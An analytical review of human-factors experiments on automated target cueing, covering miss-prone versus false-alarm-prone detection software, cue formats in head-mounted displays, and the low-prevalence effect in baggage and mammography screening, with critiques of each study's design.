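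Monfort and colleagues analysed data from 140 people (83 students and 57 online workers), whom they had randomly assigned to miss-prone or false-alarm-prone cues. Everyone practised with a perfect version of the software and a very poor one, then searched nine scenes without cues. They then used six "systems" that were right 25, 40, 55, 70, 85 or 100 per cent of the time, searching nine scenes with each. After every block they rated their trust, workload and remaining mental energy.

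People with miss-prone cues never found significantly fewer tanks than they had without cues, even when three in four tanks were unmarked. As the software got worse, they searched longer, and they reported more mental fatigue than the other group.

With false-alarm-prone cues, even a fairly small proportion of errors made people miss more tanks than they did unaided. These were not omission errors in the sense used here, because every tank was marked. People either overlooked a marked tank or saw it and mistook it for something else. Overall, people given false-alarm-prone cues were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as those given miss-prone cues, and twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. They spent less time on each scene as the number of false cues rose. The harm was greatest for distant tanks, which were harder to tell from the houses that the software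 also marked.

Participants' ratings reflected little of this. Trust and workload changed with reliability in much the same way in both groups, and neither group ever trusted the software more than it trusted its own judgment. Monfort and colleagues suggest that the clutter of false marks overwhelmed people until they stopped searching properly. They advise limiting how far soldiers can lower the threshold on their own equipment, because a soldier who lowers it to avoid missing enemies might miss more of them without noticing.

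### What changed along with the cues

The design makes part of this result hard to interpret. Each block had 36 objects that the software handled either correctly or incorrectly. All 36 were tanks for the miss-prone group, but for the other group, marked houses replaced tanks as reliability fell.

| Reliability | Miss-prone: tanks marked | Miss-prone: tanks unmarked | False-alarm-prone: tanks marked | False-alarm-prone: houses marked |
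|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| 85% | 30 | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| 70% | 25 | 11 | 25 | 11 |
| 55% | 20 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| 40% | 14 | 22 | 14 | 22 |
| 25% | 9 | 27 | 9 | 27 |

(The paper prints 27 errors at 40 per cent, which must be a misprint, because the objects would then add up to 41.)

At the lowest level, the false-alarm group had an average of one tank to find per scene, while the miss-prone group had four. People with fewer tanks to click on finish sooner, however carefully they search, so the shorter search times are poor evidence that people gave up.

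The measure of false alarms has a similar flaw. Monfort and colleagues recorded whether each click was on a tank. Suppose someone always clicks on 90 per cent of the tanks and 5 per cent of the marked houses. At 85 per cent reliability, about one click in 90 is wrong. At 25 per cent, one click in seven is wrong, although the person's behaviour has not changed. Monfort and colleagues conclude that people complied more with false cues as the software got worse, but the rise may only reflect the larger number of marked houses.

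The miss rate is better evidence because it is a share of the tanks present. But people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, with or without cues. If the unaided scenes contained the usual 36 tanks, the comparison at 25 per cent reliability was between cued scenes with few tanks and unaided scenes with many. This would matter little at 85 per cent, where 30 tanks remained. However, Monfort and colleagues estimated the effect from a curve fitted across the levels of reliability, so the blocks with few tanks also influenced the estimate for the blocks with many. An experiment that kept 36 tanks in every block and lowered reliability by adding marked houses would separate the effect of unreliable cues from the effect of rare tanks.

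The reassuring result for miss-prone cues also needs qualifying, because it combines marked and unmarked tanks. At 85 per cent reliability, only six of the 36 tanks were unmarked. Someone who finds 90 per cent of tanks unaided will find about 32 of the 36. If the marks raise that rate to 98 per cent for the 30 marked tanks, the person can overlook three of the six unmarked ones and still match the unaided score. At 25 per cent reliability, 27 tanks were unmarked, and people could not have kept up their total without searching for those nearly as well as before.

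They had good reason to do so, because training had shown them how much the software could miss, trees and buildings never hid a tank, and they had no time limit. The film readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study did not know that their software would do worse than usual, and they detected far fewer of the cancers it left unmarked. Monfort and colleagues accept that misses might do more harm than false alarms in a harder search.

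The unaided scenes always came first, so practice should have improved people's performance in the later, aided blocks. This makes the harm from false cues more credible and the absence of harm from misses less credible. Motivation could also matter, since the online workers received $3 for about 39 minutes and a soldier on patrol would try harder, although Monfort and colleagues doubt that anyone could keep up the extra effort for hours.

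Their percentages are also on a different scale from those of Wickens and Dixon. Each scene had 30 trees, and the software marked none of them. If leaving a tree unmarked counted as a correct response, the 270 trees in a block would raise the score of the "25 per cent reliable" software to 279 correct out of 306 objects, or 91 per cent.

### Crying wolf

If false cues do harm by teaching people to ignore the software, people should respond slowly or not at all to later cues. This failure of compliance is called the "cry wolf" effect, a name that goes back to work by the psychologist Breznitz in the 1980s. Monfort and colleagues reported a different pattern, in which participants accepted fewer true cues but, by the researchers' interpretation, more false ones.

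There is good evidence that people answer fewer alarms when more of them are false. Schuler pooled 22 studies in which people had a second task besides the aided one. For every 10-point drop in the alarms' predictive value, the share of alarms that people acted on without checking fell by about 7 points. People also checked more alarms before acting, so a drop in blind compliance does not necessarily mean that they are ignoring the alarms.

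Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) that separated the two responses. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant with alarm systems whose alarms were true between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. They ignored many alarms from the least reliable systems when they could not check them, but far fewer when they could, even when checking took more effort. However, they began to ignore alarms again when the second task was harder.

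An operator with a camera or a sight can nearly always check a cue by looking, so the effect should be weak in an analyst with time to spare and stronger in a busy crew. Chen and Terrence's simulator results are consistent with this. Gunners missed more of the cued enemies when the robot task was more demanding, though lack of time alone could also explain those misses.

Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton found no sign of the effect in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*. Sixty students earned three points a second by keeping a mouse pointer on a moving box. They could earn another 100 points by switching to a hidden window when a cart was full, and a tone signalled when to look. Four groups had tones of equal sensitivity (d′ of 2.32) but different thresholds. The tone sounded for 67 per cent of full carts and 3 per cent of the others at the most cautious threshold, and for 91 and 15 per cent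 at the most liberal.

Students in every group answered about 97 per cent of the tones, and no group was slower than another. Students whose tone missed more carts did not look for carts more often on their own. Zuniga and colleagues concluded that people respond to how often an alarm sounds and pay no attention to how often it is right.

That conclusion goes too far. If people answer nearly every alarm, the number of answers will rise with the number of alarms. Answering every one was also the right thing to do in this game. A two-second look lost six points and could earn 100, so looking was worthwhile whenever the chance of a full cart exceeded about 6 per cent, and most of the tones were true. Zuniga and colleagues themselves attribute the result largely to how few points a look lost. They reproduced it with a computer model of learning that reinforced whatever choice had led to a full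 cart but applied no special penalty for a false alarm. Students might have behaved differently if the tone had been false nine times in ten, or if each look had exposed them to enemy fire.

Cueing software can also change how much evidence people require without making them better at the task. In *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition*, image analysts had higher hit and false-alarm rates when the software was more reliable. They had become more willing to accept what the software marked, and signal detection analysis showed a change in criterion rather than in performance as such. More reliable software would therefore appear helpful if only hits were counted and harmful if only false alarms were counted.

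### Software that misses most targets

De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) tested target recognition software with low, medium and high reliability in a detailed simulation of a reconnaissance mission. Participants supervised several unmanned air and ground vehicles at once. People and software together did better than either did alone. According to Monfort and colleagues, the software helped even when it missed 70 per cent of the targets.

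This is far below any published crossover, but it is easy to reconcile with the arithmetic of cueing. If U is the share of targets that operators find unaided, A the share of cued targets they accept, and F the share of uncued targets they find, then the software raises the total once it marks more than

h = (U − F) / (A − F)

of the targets. Operators who search for uncued targets as well as they would without software have an F equal to U, and the break-even point is then zero. Every target the software marks is a gain. De Visser and Parasuraman's participants may have been close to this, because they were too busy to find everything themselves and so a few correct marks relieved them of some work.

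In the earlier worked example, where the analyst found 40 per cent of uncued targets, the software had to mark 73 per cent of all targets to break even. It would have to mark only 40 per cent if the analyst found 70 per cent of uncued targets, but 80 per cent if the analyst found 20 per cent. Trust in the software can therefore raise the requirement by leading the analyst to miss more uncued targets. Software that marks 75 per cent of targets helps when the analyst finds 40 per cent of the rest, but does harm if growing trust lowers that to 20 per cent.

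*Effects of cues on target search behavior* (2015) reports that participants found the search less effortful when the cues were highly valid. It concludes that people choose to concentrate on the suspected areas, and that this choice determines how they scan the screen, how much effort they put into each decision and how accurate they are. White and Davis (2010), in *Effects of cue reliability on target detection and visual scanning*, studied both scanning and detection for the Army Research Laboratory. Measuring both is useful because a detection score cannot show whether an operator who missed an uncued target never looked at it or looked and rejected it.

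### Why one percentage cannot be the threshold

Very different software could meet an army's requirement of "at least 70 per cent reliable". It could mark every tank but also many houses, or it could mark no houses but leave three tanks in ten unmarked. In the experiment by Monfort and colleagues, the first kind of software made people miss tanks and the second did not. The experiment's design exaggerates this difference, and in other experiments the software's misses have done more harm than its false alarms, but nobody has found that the two kinds of error have the same effect.

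A harder task can raise or lower the reliability a cue needs before it helps. In Adams's ship experiment, cues helped most on the most distorted images, where people could see little for themselves and the program was usually right. People could see just as little of the distant tanks, but the marks there were often wrong and people had no good way to check them. Monfort and colleagues suggest that where software is poor at long range, it might mark only the nearer targets and leave soldiers to concentrate on the distant ones. That would work only if soldiers kept searching the distance while marks appeared closer to them.

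How reliable a cue must be also depends on what the army wants from it. Software may save time at a level of reliability that does not improve accuracy, or free the gunner for other work while more civilians go unnoticed. Soldiers' opinions are a poor substitute for measuring these effects, because trust ratings in the tank experiment differed little between harmful and harmless cues.

Finally, a percentage of right and wrong answers doesn't account for a cue that is nearly right. A mark a few degrees to one side of a hidden soldier counts as a hit if the software only has to detect him, but as a false cue if the mark has to be on a person. Graybeal later had soldiers search scenes without cues, with perfect cues, and with cues displaced from the threat by various angles. The cues helped substantially, but spatial imprecision had negative effects.

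## Head-mounted displays and the way a cue is drawn

Two headsets that run the same detection software can lead their wearers to make different mistakes if they draw the cues differently. A box directly over a suspected tank leaves the wearer little to do except look. An arrow at the bottom of the visor gives only a direction, so the wearer still has to search. Most experiments on cue format have measured how much time each kind of cue saves. A few have also tested what happens when the cue is wrong or when something more important than the cued target is nearby.

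### Choices in drawing a cue

A head-mounted display adds symbols to the wearer's view through a visor or eyepiece. A world-referenced cue, such as a box around a tank, stays attached to its place in the scene, so the headset redraws it as the wearer's head turns. A screen-referenced cue stays at one place on the display. It may be an arrow that rotates to show which way to turn, or a small map with the target marked.

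The cue can also appear on a handheld device. A visor saves the wearer from looking down and refocusing, but its symbols overlay the scene and can hide a small target or the details that identify it. The vibrating cues Chen and Terrence gave gunners don't hide anything, but they indicate only a rough direction.

World-referenced cues depend on fast, accurate head tracking. If the alignment is slightly off, a box meant for one person may fall on the person next to them. Designers can avoid implying too much precision by marking a sector instead of a single object. They also decide whether a cue stays in view for the whole search or appears only when the target does, and whether it is a bold outline or a faint glow.

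### A nuclear device beside a tank

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) compared world-referenced and screen-referenced cues in a room with hilly terrain projected on the walls. The participants were eight army personnel and eight civilians from a university. They wore glasses that imitated a headset by drawing symbols in the central 60 degrees of the view. On each trial they looked for a tank, a soldier or a land mine while occasionally pressing a button to reset a bar on the display.

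Half of the targets had a cue, and the cues were never wrong. Every tank had one, as did half of the mines, but no soldier did. The cue was an arrow that pointed towards the target and turned into a small frame when the target came into view. The world-referenced display drew the frame around the target. The screen-referenced display drew it where the arrow had been, so it showed only that the target was somewhere in view.

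In one trial in ten, the scene also contained a nuclear device, always within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The device never had a cue. The experimenters drew it with more contrast than the other targets and told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else.

Participants found about 98 per cent of the tanks and soldiers. They found the device 72 per cent of the time when it was near an uncued soldier, but only 53 per cent when it was near a cued tank. The cues did help with ordinary targets, as participants found cued mines much faster than uncued ones and about as accurately.

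Yeh and colleagues attributed the 19-point gap to the cue drawing attention to the tank and away from everything else, but some of the gap may have had other causes. The experiment had no uncued tanks, so it cannot show whether tanks distract people more than soldiers do even without an arrow. Each trial also ended after one report, so a participant who followed the arrow could report the tank before looking at anything else.

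Stopping early would still be a harmful effect of the cue, but it would need a different remedy from attentional tunnelling. A rule that crews search the surroundings after every cued target would help people who stop too soon, but not people who have the device in view and fail to notice it. The arrow seems to have brought people close to the device, because when they found it, they found it sooner near a cued tank than near an uncued soldier.

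Participants with world-referenced symbols found the device 17 per cent more often than those with screen-referenced symbols, and Yeh and colleagues concluded that fixing the symbols to the world somewhat reduced tunnelling. The evidence for this is thin, because only eight people used each display and the difference was significant only when the device was near a soldier, where there was no cue to cause tunnelling. The world-referenced symbols, which included a compass scale along the horizon, may have encouraged people to look at the terrain in general.

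But those symbols also made people less accurate at telling friendly tanks and soldiers from enemy ones, for reasons the researchers could not explain. The frame around the target probably wasn't the cause, because accuracy also fell for soldiers, who had no frame around them. People also took longer to report a target's compass direction, because the scale went out of view when they looked down.

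The group's journal article of 1999, *Target cuing in visual search*, added an experiment with a handheld display, which reduced the tunnelling further.

### When the cue is sometimes wrong

If people overlook the device because they trust the arrow, a less reliable arrow should make them look around more. Yeh and Wickens tested this in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001). Sixteen military personnel piloted a simulated unmanned aircraft and searched for targets camouflaged in the terrain. Some targets had cues, which were 100 or 75 per cent reliable. The experimenters also varied how realistic the terrain looked. *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000) appears to describe the same experiment and adds that only half the participants steered, while the others watched.

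In Yeh's (2000) dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, cues again helped people find expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones. But people found more of the unexpected targets near a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable. Neither the realism of the terrain nor the steering directly changed how much people trusted the display. Realistic terrain affected performance by making the targets harder to see, and steering affected it by adding to the workload.

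This agrees with the evidence that people keep searching on their own when their software often misses targets. It is not a reason to make cues worse, because poorer cues also help less with ordinary targets.

In two experiments reported in *Head-Up vs. Head-Down* (Yeh, Wickens and colleagues, 2001), people trusted cues less when the cues gave only a target's approximate position. After the cueing failed unexpectedly, the people with less trust spread their attention more widely.

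### How exact a cue must be

In those experiments, cues that were off by more than 7.5 degrees helped almost as much as more precise ones. Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003), in *Head Up versus Head Down*, report that when the display was nearly empty, people found cued targets better with a headset than with a handheld device, however precise the cue was. The headset gave no such advantage for uncued targets.

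When the headset also displayed information unrelated to the search, people detected targets less well than with the handheld device. The loss grew with the amount of information they had to inspect. An army might therefore see a benefit from headset cues in a trial but lose it after adding maps, messages and the positions of friendly units to the same visor.

Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues*, measured how many seconds a misplaced cue added to a search. The analysis covers 29 US soldiers, who used a pair of hand grips to turn a simulated infrared sight on a monitor. On each trial, an arc of people spanned 60 degrees of open ground, and one of them held a rifle. Some trials had no cue. On the others, the cue pointed exactly at the person with the rifle or 1, 3 or 5 degrees to one side. The soldiers had a minute to find that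 person.

The table gives the average time that each cue saved compared with searching without one.

| Error in the cue's direction | Close range | Intermediate range | Distant range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 s | 14.0 s | 21.2 s |
| 1° | 4.3 s | 13.4 s | 18.1 s |
| 3° | 3.9 s | 11.9 s | 13.4 s |
| 5° | 4.2 s | 10.6 s | 12.9 s |

Even the least precise cue saved time at every range. At the distant range, soldiers found the person with the rifle on 71 per cent of trials without a cue and on 94 per cent or more with any of the cues. When the people in the distant arc stood half a metre apart, soldiers without a cue found the person with the rifle on 39 per cent of trials.

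The sight probably explains why performance worsened so sharply between 1 and 3 degrees of cue error at the distant range. Soldiers could not recognise a rifle at that range without zooming in, which narrowed the view to 2.7 degrees. If they centred the zoomed view on a cue that was 1 degree off, the person with the rifle was still in view, but with an error of 3 or 5 degrees that person was outside it and the soldier had to start searching. In the earlier headset experiments people looked at a wide scene, which may be why errors of several degrees mattered so little. The precision a cue needs would then depend on how much of the scene the operator can see at once.

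This experiment cannot show whether imprecise cues lead soldiers to pick the wrong person, which is the error that matters most in a real crowd. In dense scenes the cue was often closer to an unarmed person than to the armed one. But Graybeal and colleagues counted a response as correct if the soldier aimed within 1.35 degrees of the armed person, so a soldier who selected whoever was under a cue with a 1-degree error would have scored a hit. They chose this generous rule because they were interested in search time, and nobody else in the scene carried anything that resembled a rifle.

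There was also an armed person on every trial, so the soldiers never received a cue when there was nothing to find.

### An arrow that pointed to a lookalike

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, did test cues that led to the wrong object. Their 56 participants, students in an introductory psychology course, wore a commercial headset in a real room. Around them, on shelves, tables and the floor, stood 48 small models made of coloured toy bricks. Before each search, a student studied a picture of one model for five seconds. The student then looked for it without a cue or with one of three kinds of help:

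- an arrow that always pointed towards the model, wherever the student looked
- a minimap of the room, at a fixed place on the display, with the model's position highlighted
- an icon, which was a picture of the model that stayed on the display but gave no location

Without a cue, students chose the right model 65 per cent of the time. All three cues improved accuracy overall. The arrow was the fastest, saving about 10 seconds per search, and the minimap took two or three seconds longer than the arrow. Students were slower with the icon than with no cue, apparently because they compared many models with the picture.

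For half of the students, the cues were always right. The other 28 knew that the cues might not be perfectly reliable, and for them each kind of cue was wrong on two of its 12 trials. On those trials the model was not in the room, and the arrow and the minimap indicated a lookalike that differed from it in two features, such as colour and shape. The right response was to report that the model was absent by selecting a plain blue block.

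| | Correct when the cue was right | Correct when the model was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Icon | 80% | 43% |

The minimap's results were almost the same as the arrow's. (One sentence in the paper gives 57 per cent for the icon when the model was absent, but this conflicts with the other figures and seems to be the error rate.) If people behaved the same way at other levels of reliability, the arrow would give more correct answers than the icon if it was right more than about 77 per cent of the time. That calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but an army might prefer the slower icon, even with better software, where a wrong choice means firing at the wrong vehicle.

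### Why people accepted the lookalike

Warden and colleagues explain the arrow's speed with a simple model of search. Suppose that a room contains n objects, that rejecting each one takes T seconds, and that confirming and reporting the target takes a seconds. On average, people come across the target after inspecting half of the objects, so

unaided search time = a + nT/2.

With an arrow, people inspect only one object, so their search time falls to a + T, where T is the time to inspect one object and a is the time spent on everything else. Warden and colleagues estimate T at about 0.4 seconds. With 48 objects, the arrow should therefore save a little over nine seconds, which is close to the saving Warden and colleagues observed.

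By the same model's estimate, a student who doubts the lookalike and wants to reject the arrow needs about 19 seconds to inspect all 48 models and be sure that the right one is absent. In the experiment, students who correctly overruled the arrow took 41 seconds on average, and those who answered wrongly took 11. Following the arrow was therefore tempting even for someone with doubts, and the temptation would be stronger for a soldier exposed to fire while searching.

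Warden and colleagues attribute most of the errors with the wrong arrow to automation bias, but the icon results suggest a smaller effect. The icon never misled students, because it still showed the model they were looking for. They still answered wrongly on 57 per cent of the trials where that model was absent. Many people would evidently have chosen a lookalike without a false cue, and those with neither a cue nor a picture to compare might have done so even more often. The error rate with the wrong arrow was 87 per cent, so the false cue may account for 30 percentage points or fewer.

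The researchers also suggest that people follow a world-referenced arrow more blindly because it is more immersive. But the minimap, a flat diagram at a fixed place on the display, led to the same errors. The arrow and the minimap both gave only a location, so students had to check the model against their memory of a picture they had last seen many seconds before, while with the icon they could still see the picture. If memory was the problem, showing a reference picture beside the arrow could prevent some of the errors without slowing the search as much as the icon did.

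Other evidence on whether immersive cues are more dangerous is mixed. Warden and colleagues cite an experiment by Mifsud and others in which people often failed to notice errors in a directional cue in a headset. They also cite the 2001 experiment by Yeh and Wickens, but describe it as a comparison of headset and handheld cues that were 85 per cent reliable, which does not match its published abstract. Yeh and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment on head-up displays, which project symbols into a pilot's forward view. It found that world-referenced symbols removed the displays' disadvantage for noticing unexpected events, but a later meta-analysis cited by Warden and colleagues found that such symbols had a disadvantage of their own. In the 1998 experiment, people with world-referenced symbols found more of the nuclear devices.

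The evidence better supports a narrower trade-off. A cue that gives a location saves the most time because people can skip the rest of the scene, but they then miss the information there. Drawing the cue more realistically may add little to this trade-off.

Warden's (2024) dissertation, *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, extended the work to pairs of cues. Two cues were especially helpful when the target was outside the searcher's field of view. People generally followed wrong cues blindly, slightly more often with two cues than with one. There was also a trend towards missing an uncued target that was less expected but had higher priority, as with the nuclear device.

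### Bold boxes and soft highlights

A fainter cue might draw attention to a target without keeping it there. In earlier experiments with still images, people searched better with a soft highlight than with a hard outline. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* tested this idea in a moving scene. Forty active-duty soldiers, all men, guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality. A figure in uniform walked towards them, and they had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether to shoot or let the figure pass. They also had to report any civilian who appeared in one of four windows.

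Each soldier did one block of trials with a yellow box around the approaching figure, one with a soft yellow glow, and one with no mark. The software also marked about a third of the civilians walking nearby, so three or four false cues were usually in view.

Neither kind of mark changed how often the soldiers mistook friend for enemy, or how quickly they first looked at the approaching figure. With the box, they decided when the figure was 25 metres away on average, compared with about 28 without a mark. They reported 87.5 per cent of the civilians in the windows, and the marks made no notable difference to this rate.

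The soft glow had drawbacks. Several soldiers said it hurt their eyes, probably because its grainy pattern flickered. The soldiers rated it as more frustrating than having no mark, and they looked more at the general surroundings and less at the approaching figure. With the glow, they reported 81 per cent of the civilians who appeared while they were looking at that figure, against 90 per cent of those whose appearance did not depend on where they were looking. The researchers treat that last result as tentative.

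This was a weak test of tunnelling, as the researchers acknowledge. A civilian appeared on 80 per cent of the trials, always in one of the same four windows, and kept moving slightly. Soldiers often reported the civilian without looking directly at the window. The experiment could not measure commission errors caused by the false cues, because the soldiers were told to ignore marked civilians and never had to decide whether one was a threat. The marks also did not show whether the approaching figure was a friend or an enemy.

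Even without a label, a plain box may give some information about whether a person is hostile. Software trained mostly on enemy uniforms, for instance, may detect enemies more reliably than friends. Suppose it marks 80 per cent of hostile people and 40 per cent of friendly ones. If both are equally common, two in three marked people are hostile, compared with one in four unmarked people.

In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) studied how 28 soldiers used a detector in a virtual environment. The detector was biased towards hostile people, biased towards friendly people or unbiased. It helped the soldiers detect people, especially at night. When judging whether a marked person was hostile, the soldiers shifted their criterion in the direction of the detector's bias, but by less than was ideal. People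 in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments with coloured dots had also shifted too little.

The shift helps only while the detector's bias stays the same. If the enemy starts wearing a uniform that the software rarely detects, soldiers who have learned that a missing box suggests a friend will be slower to recognise the threat.

### Too few surprises, or too many

Using only a few critical cases gives imprecise results, as in the mammography trials, but participants who have encountered several nuclear devices begin to expect another.

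Warden and colleagues surprised each student in the less reliable group with only two wrong arrows, so their 13 per cent represents about seven correct answers out of 56. In 1998, Yeh and colleagues gave each person at least 20 trials with the device, which makes their percentages steadier. But participants knew about the device from the start and saw it in one trial in ten, so it was closer to a rare target than to a surprise. Surprise was lowest in the checkpoint study, where soldiers could expect a civilian in a window on most trials.

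An experimenter could avoid the problem by giving each person only one surprise and testing many more people. The experiment would need about 100 people with the cue and another 100 without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 72 to 53 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The largest headset experiment described here had 56 participants.

Soldiers on patrol would encounter such events far less often than any of these participants did, so the experiments may understate how often soldiers would miss an important uncued object.

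## Rare targets: evidence from search laboratories, airports and breast screening

Most cueing experiments contain far more targets than an analyst or a patrol would meet in the same amount of searching. This changes how much an operator can learn from a cue, even when the software is identical. Suppose a cuer searches 1,000 patches of ground, each holding one target or none, and marks 90 per cent of the patches with a target and 5 per cent of those without.

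| | 20 targets in 1,000 patches | 500 targets in 1,000 patches |
|---|---|---|
| True cues | 18 | 450 |
| False cues | 49 | 25 |
| **Predictive value of a cue** | **27%** | **95%** |
| Uncued targets | 2 | 50 |
| Uncued patches that hold a target | 1 in 467 | about 1 in 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.9% | 92.5% |

If p is the target prevalence, and h and f are the cuer's hit and false-alarm rates, then

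predictive value = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f).

A cue multiplies the odds that a patch holds a target by h/f, which is 18 for this cuer. When half the patches hold targets, the odds rise from 1:1 to 18:1. When only 20 in 1,000 do, the odds rise from 1:49 to 18:49, so most cues are still false. With one target in 1,000 patches, fewer than 2 cues in 100 would be right.

Overall accuracy does not reflect this. It is slightly higher when targets are rare, because the cuer is scored as correct for the hundreds of empty patches it leaves unmarked. An accuracy figure from a trial with many targets is therefore a poor guide to how often a cue will be right in the field. To make 95 per cent of cues right with only 20 targets, a developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent without losing any hits.

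Drivers already receive warnings of this kind. Collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of a car's collision warnings precede a real near-collision, and data from ordinary driving confirm this (Song and Wolfe, 2026, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*).

An operator who learns to use a cuer in a target-rich trial may accept cues too readily in the field if targets are rare there. For an operator with a d′ of 2 whose errors are independent of the software's, the criterion that minimizes errors on cued objects is the natural logarithm of the odds against a cued object being a target, divided by d′. With 500 targets this is about −1.4, so the operator should accept a cued object on slight evidence. With 20 targets it rises to +0.5. An operator who kept the first criterion with 20 targets would accept about 33 of the 49 false cues instead of 3, but would also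 find nearly all of the 18 cued targets instead of 12. Keeping it might still be worthwhile if a missed launcher mattered far more than a wasted report.

### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The classic demonstration, by Jeremy Wolfe and co-workers in 2005, used a simulated baggage-screening task. Kunar (2022) reports in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

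Some of this increase is sensible. An observer with a d′ of 3 who was trying only to minimise errors would miss about 7, 22 and 51 per cent of targets at those three levels. Participants' miss rates also rose, but by less. In baggage screening, however, missing a bomb is much worse than searching a bag unnecessarily.

Wolfe and a colleague later attributed the effect to two changes. Observers demand more evidence before they say "target", and they give up the search sooner. Eye tracking supports the second change, because people looking for rare targets make fewer eye movements and more often never look at the target. The two changes are hard to separate using scores for whole images, because an observer who stops early overlooks some targets but also some objects that resemble targets, and so scores much like one who demands more evidence. In easy tasks, some misses are also slips by people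 used to pressing the "no" key, but in harder tasks the effect remains even when people can correct their slips.

Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect either. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, lists trained radiologists, US airport screeners and drivers among those susceptible. Kunar describes a study in which researchers slipped mammograms with known cancers into a clinic's ordinary work, and trained readers missed 30 per cent of the cancers.

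*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the largest synthesis so far. It pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with targets on 1 to 30 per cent of trials and one with targets on 40 to 60 per cent. Observers' criteria for reporting a target were stricter at low prevalence by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), but their sensitivity did not change reliably. The shift in criterion was larger when the gap in prevalence was wider, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

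The shift was also larger, by about one standard deviation, when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues think this is because nearly all the feedback in a search for rare targets confirms that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people have only their own answers to go by, and a long run of "no" may make them wonder whether they are overlooking something. In some tasks where people classify single objects, they begin to count doubtful objects as members of the rare category.

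An imagery analyst who rarely finds out whether a reported launcher was real may therefore miss fewer rare targets than laboratory figures suggest. After weeks without a launcher, the same analyst might also become more likely to mistake a truck for one.

The estimate for feedback is imprecise, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.9 standard deviations, and it comes mostly from comparing experiments that may have differed in other ways. However, Caruso and colleagues cite recent experiments on road hazards and blood cells that varied feedback directly and found the same pattern. A bigger limitation is that most of the pooled experiments had targets on 2 to 5 per cent of trials, and very few went below 1 per cent, where cancer screening and baggage checks operate. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, possibly because some weak results went unpublished.

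Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, shifted the criterion the other way by inserting many extra images with known targets, which raised prevalence from 4 to 44 per cent. When the targets imitated tumours, hits and false alarms both rose and sensitivity stayed about the same.

### Marks on rare cancers

Cues divide a search into two parts, and targets are rarer in the uncued part. In the example with 20 targets, 2 per cent of all patches hold a target, but only about 0.2 per cent of uncued patches do. An operator whose criterion follows prevalence has reason to require more evidence before reporting a target outside the boxes, and to stop searching there sooner, beyond any caution that the rarity of targets already causes. Omission errors should therefore increase as targets become rarer, even if the cuer still marks nine targets in ten.

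Earlier work with targets on half the trials had shown that people tend to miss targets that the software leaves unmarked. In an artificial task modelled on breast screening, Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, found that ordinary marks increased these misses more when targets were rare. An interactive version, in which people clicked on a place to get the software's assessment of it, did not cause these extra misses.

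For her experiments, Kunar pasted images of cancers into real mammograms. The 40 participants were students whose average age was no more than about 20, and their only training in reading mammograms was a short session of examples and practice. In each condition they judged 1,000 images, of which 100 contained a cancer. A red box surrounded the cancer on 60 of these, marked the wrong place on 20 and was missing from 20. Another 225 boxes appeared on the 900 images without cancer, one per image. Only about one box in five was therefore on a cancer, and an image without a box had a 3 per cent chance of containing a cancer.

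In the second experiment, when the boxes appeared together with the mammogram, students missed 6 per cent of the cancers inside a box and 29 per cent of all cancers. This implies that they missed roughly 40 to 65 per cent of the cancers with no box or a box in the wrong place, depending on how the overall average weights the three kinds of image. False boxes also increased false alarms on healthy mammograms. The students had been told that the boxes could be wrong and that some cancers would have none.

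Kunar compared this automatic display with two alternatives. In the interactive mode, students first gave an answer and could then ask to see the software's boxes. In the confirm mode, they also answered first but always saw the boxes afterwards and answered again.

| | Boxes shown at once | Boxes shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (interactive mode) | 26% missed | 32% missed |
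| Second experiment (confirm mode) | 29% missed | 21% missed |

In the interactive mode, students asked for the boxes on only 34 per cent of trials. They missed more cancers than with the automatic display, but their false-alarm rate was 17 per cent, compared with 30 per cent. The confirm mode reduced misses without a significant change in false alarms.

The figures of 21 and 32 per cent come from different experiments, and Kunar encouraged students in the second to take their time after many had answered implausibly fast in the first. However, the automatic display gave similar results in both, so the groups were probably comparable. The most likely reason for the difference is that students in the interactive mode usually chose not to look at help that would have shown them cancers they had missed.

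The reason the confirm mode beat the automatic one is less clear. Its advantage came mainly from images where the box was in the wrong place. Students did not search these images again, since their second answers took about half a second. Kunar suggests that they trusted the box and changed their answer to "cancer". This counted as a success even if they never saw the cancer, because they did not have to say where it was. But if they trusted the box, they should also have accepted more false marks on healthy mammograms in the confirm mode than in the automatic one, and they did not. Perhaps they found some cancers on the first look, before a misplaced box could draw their attention away, and kept their answer.

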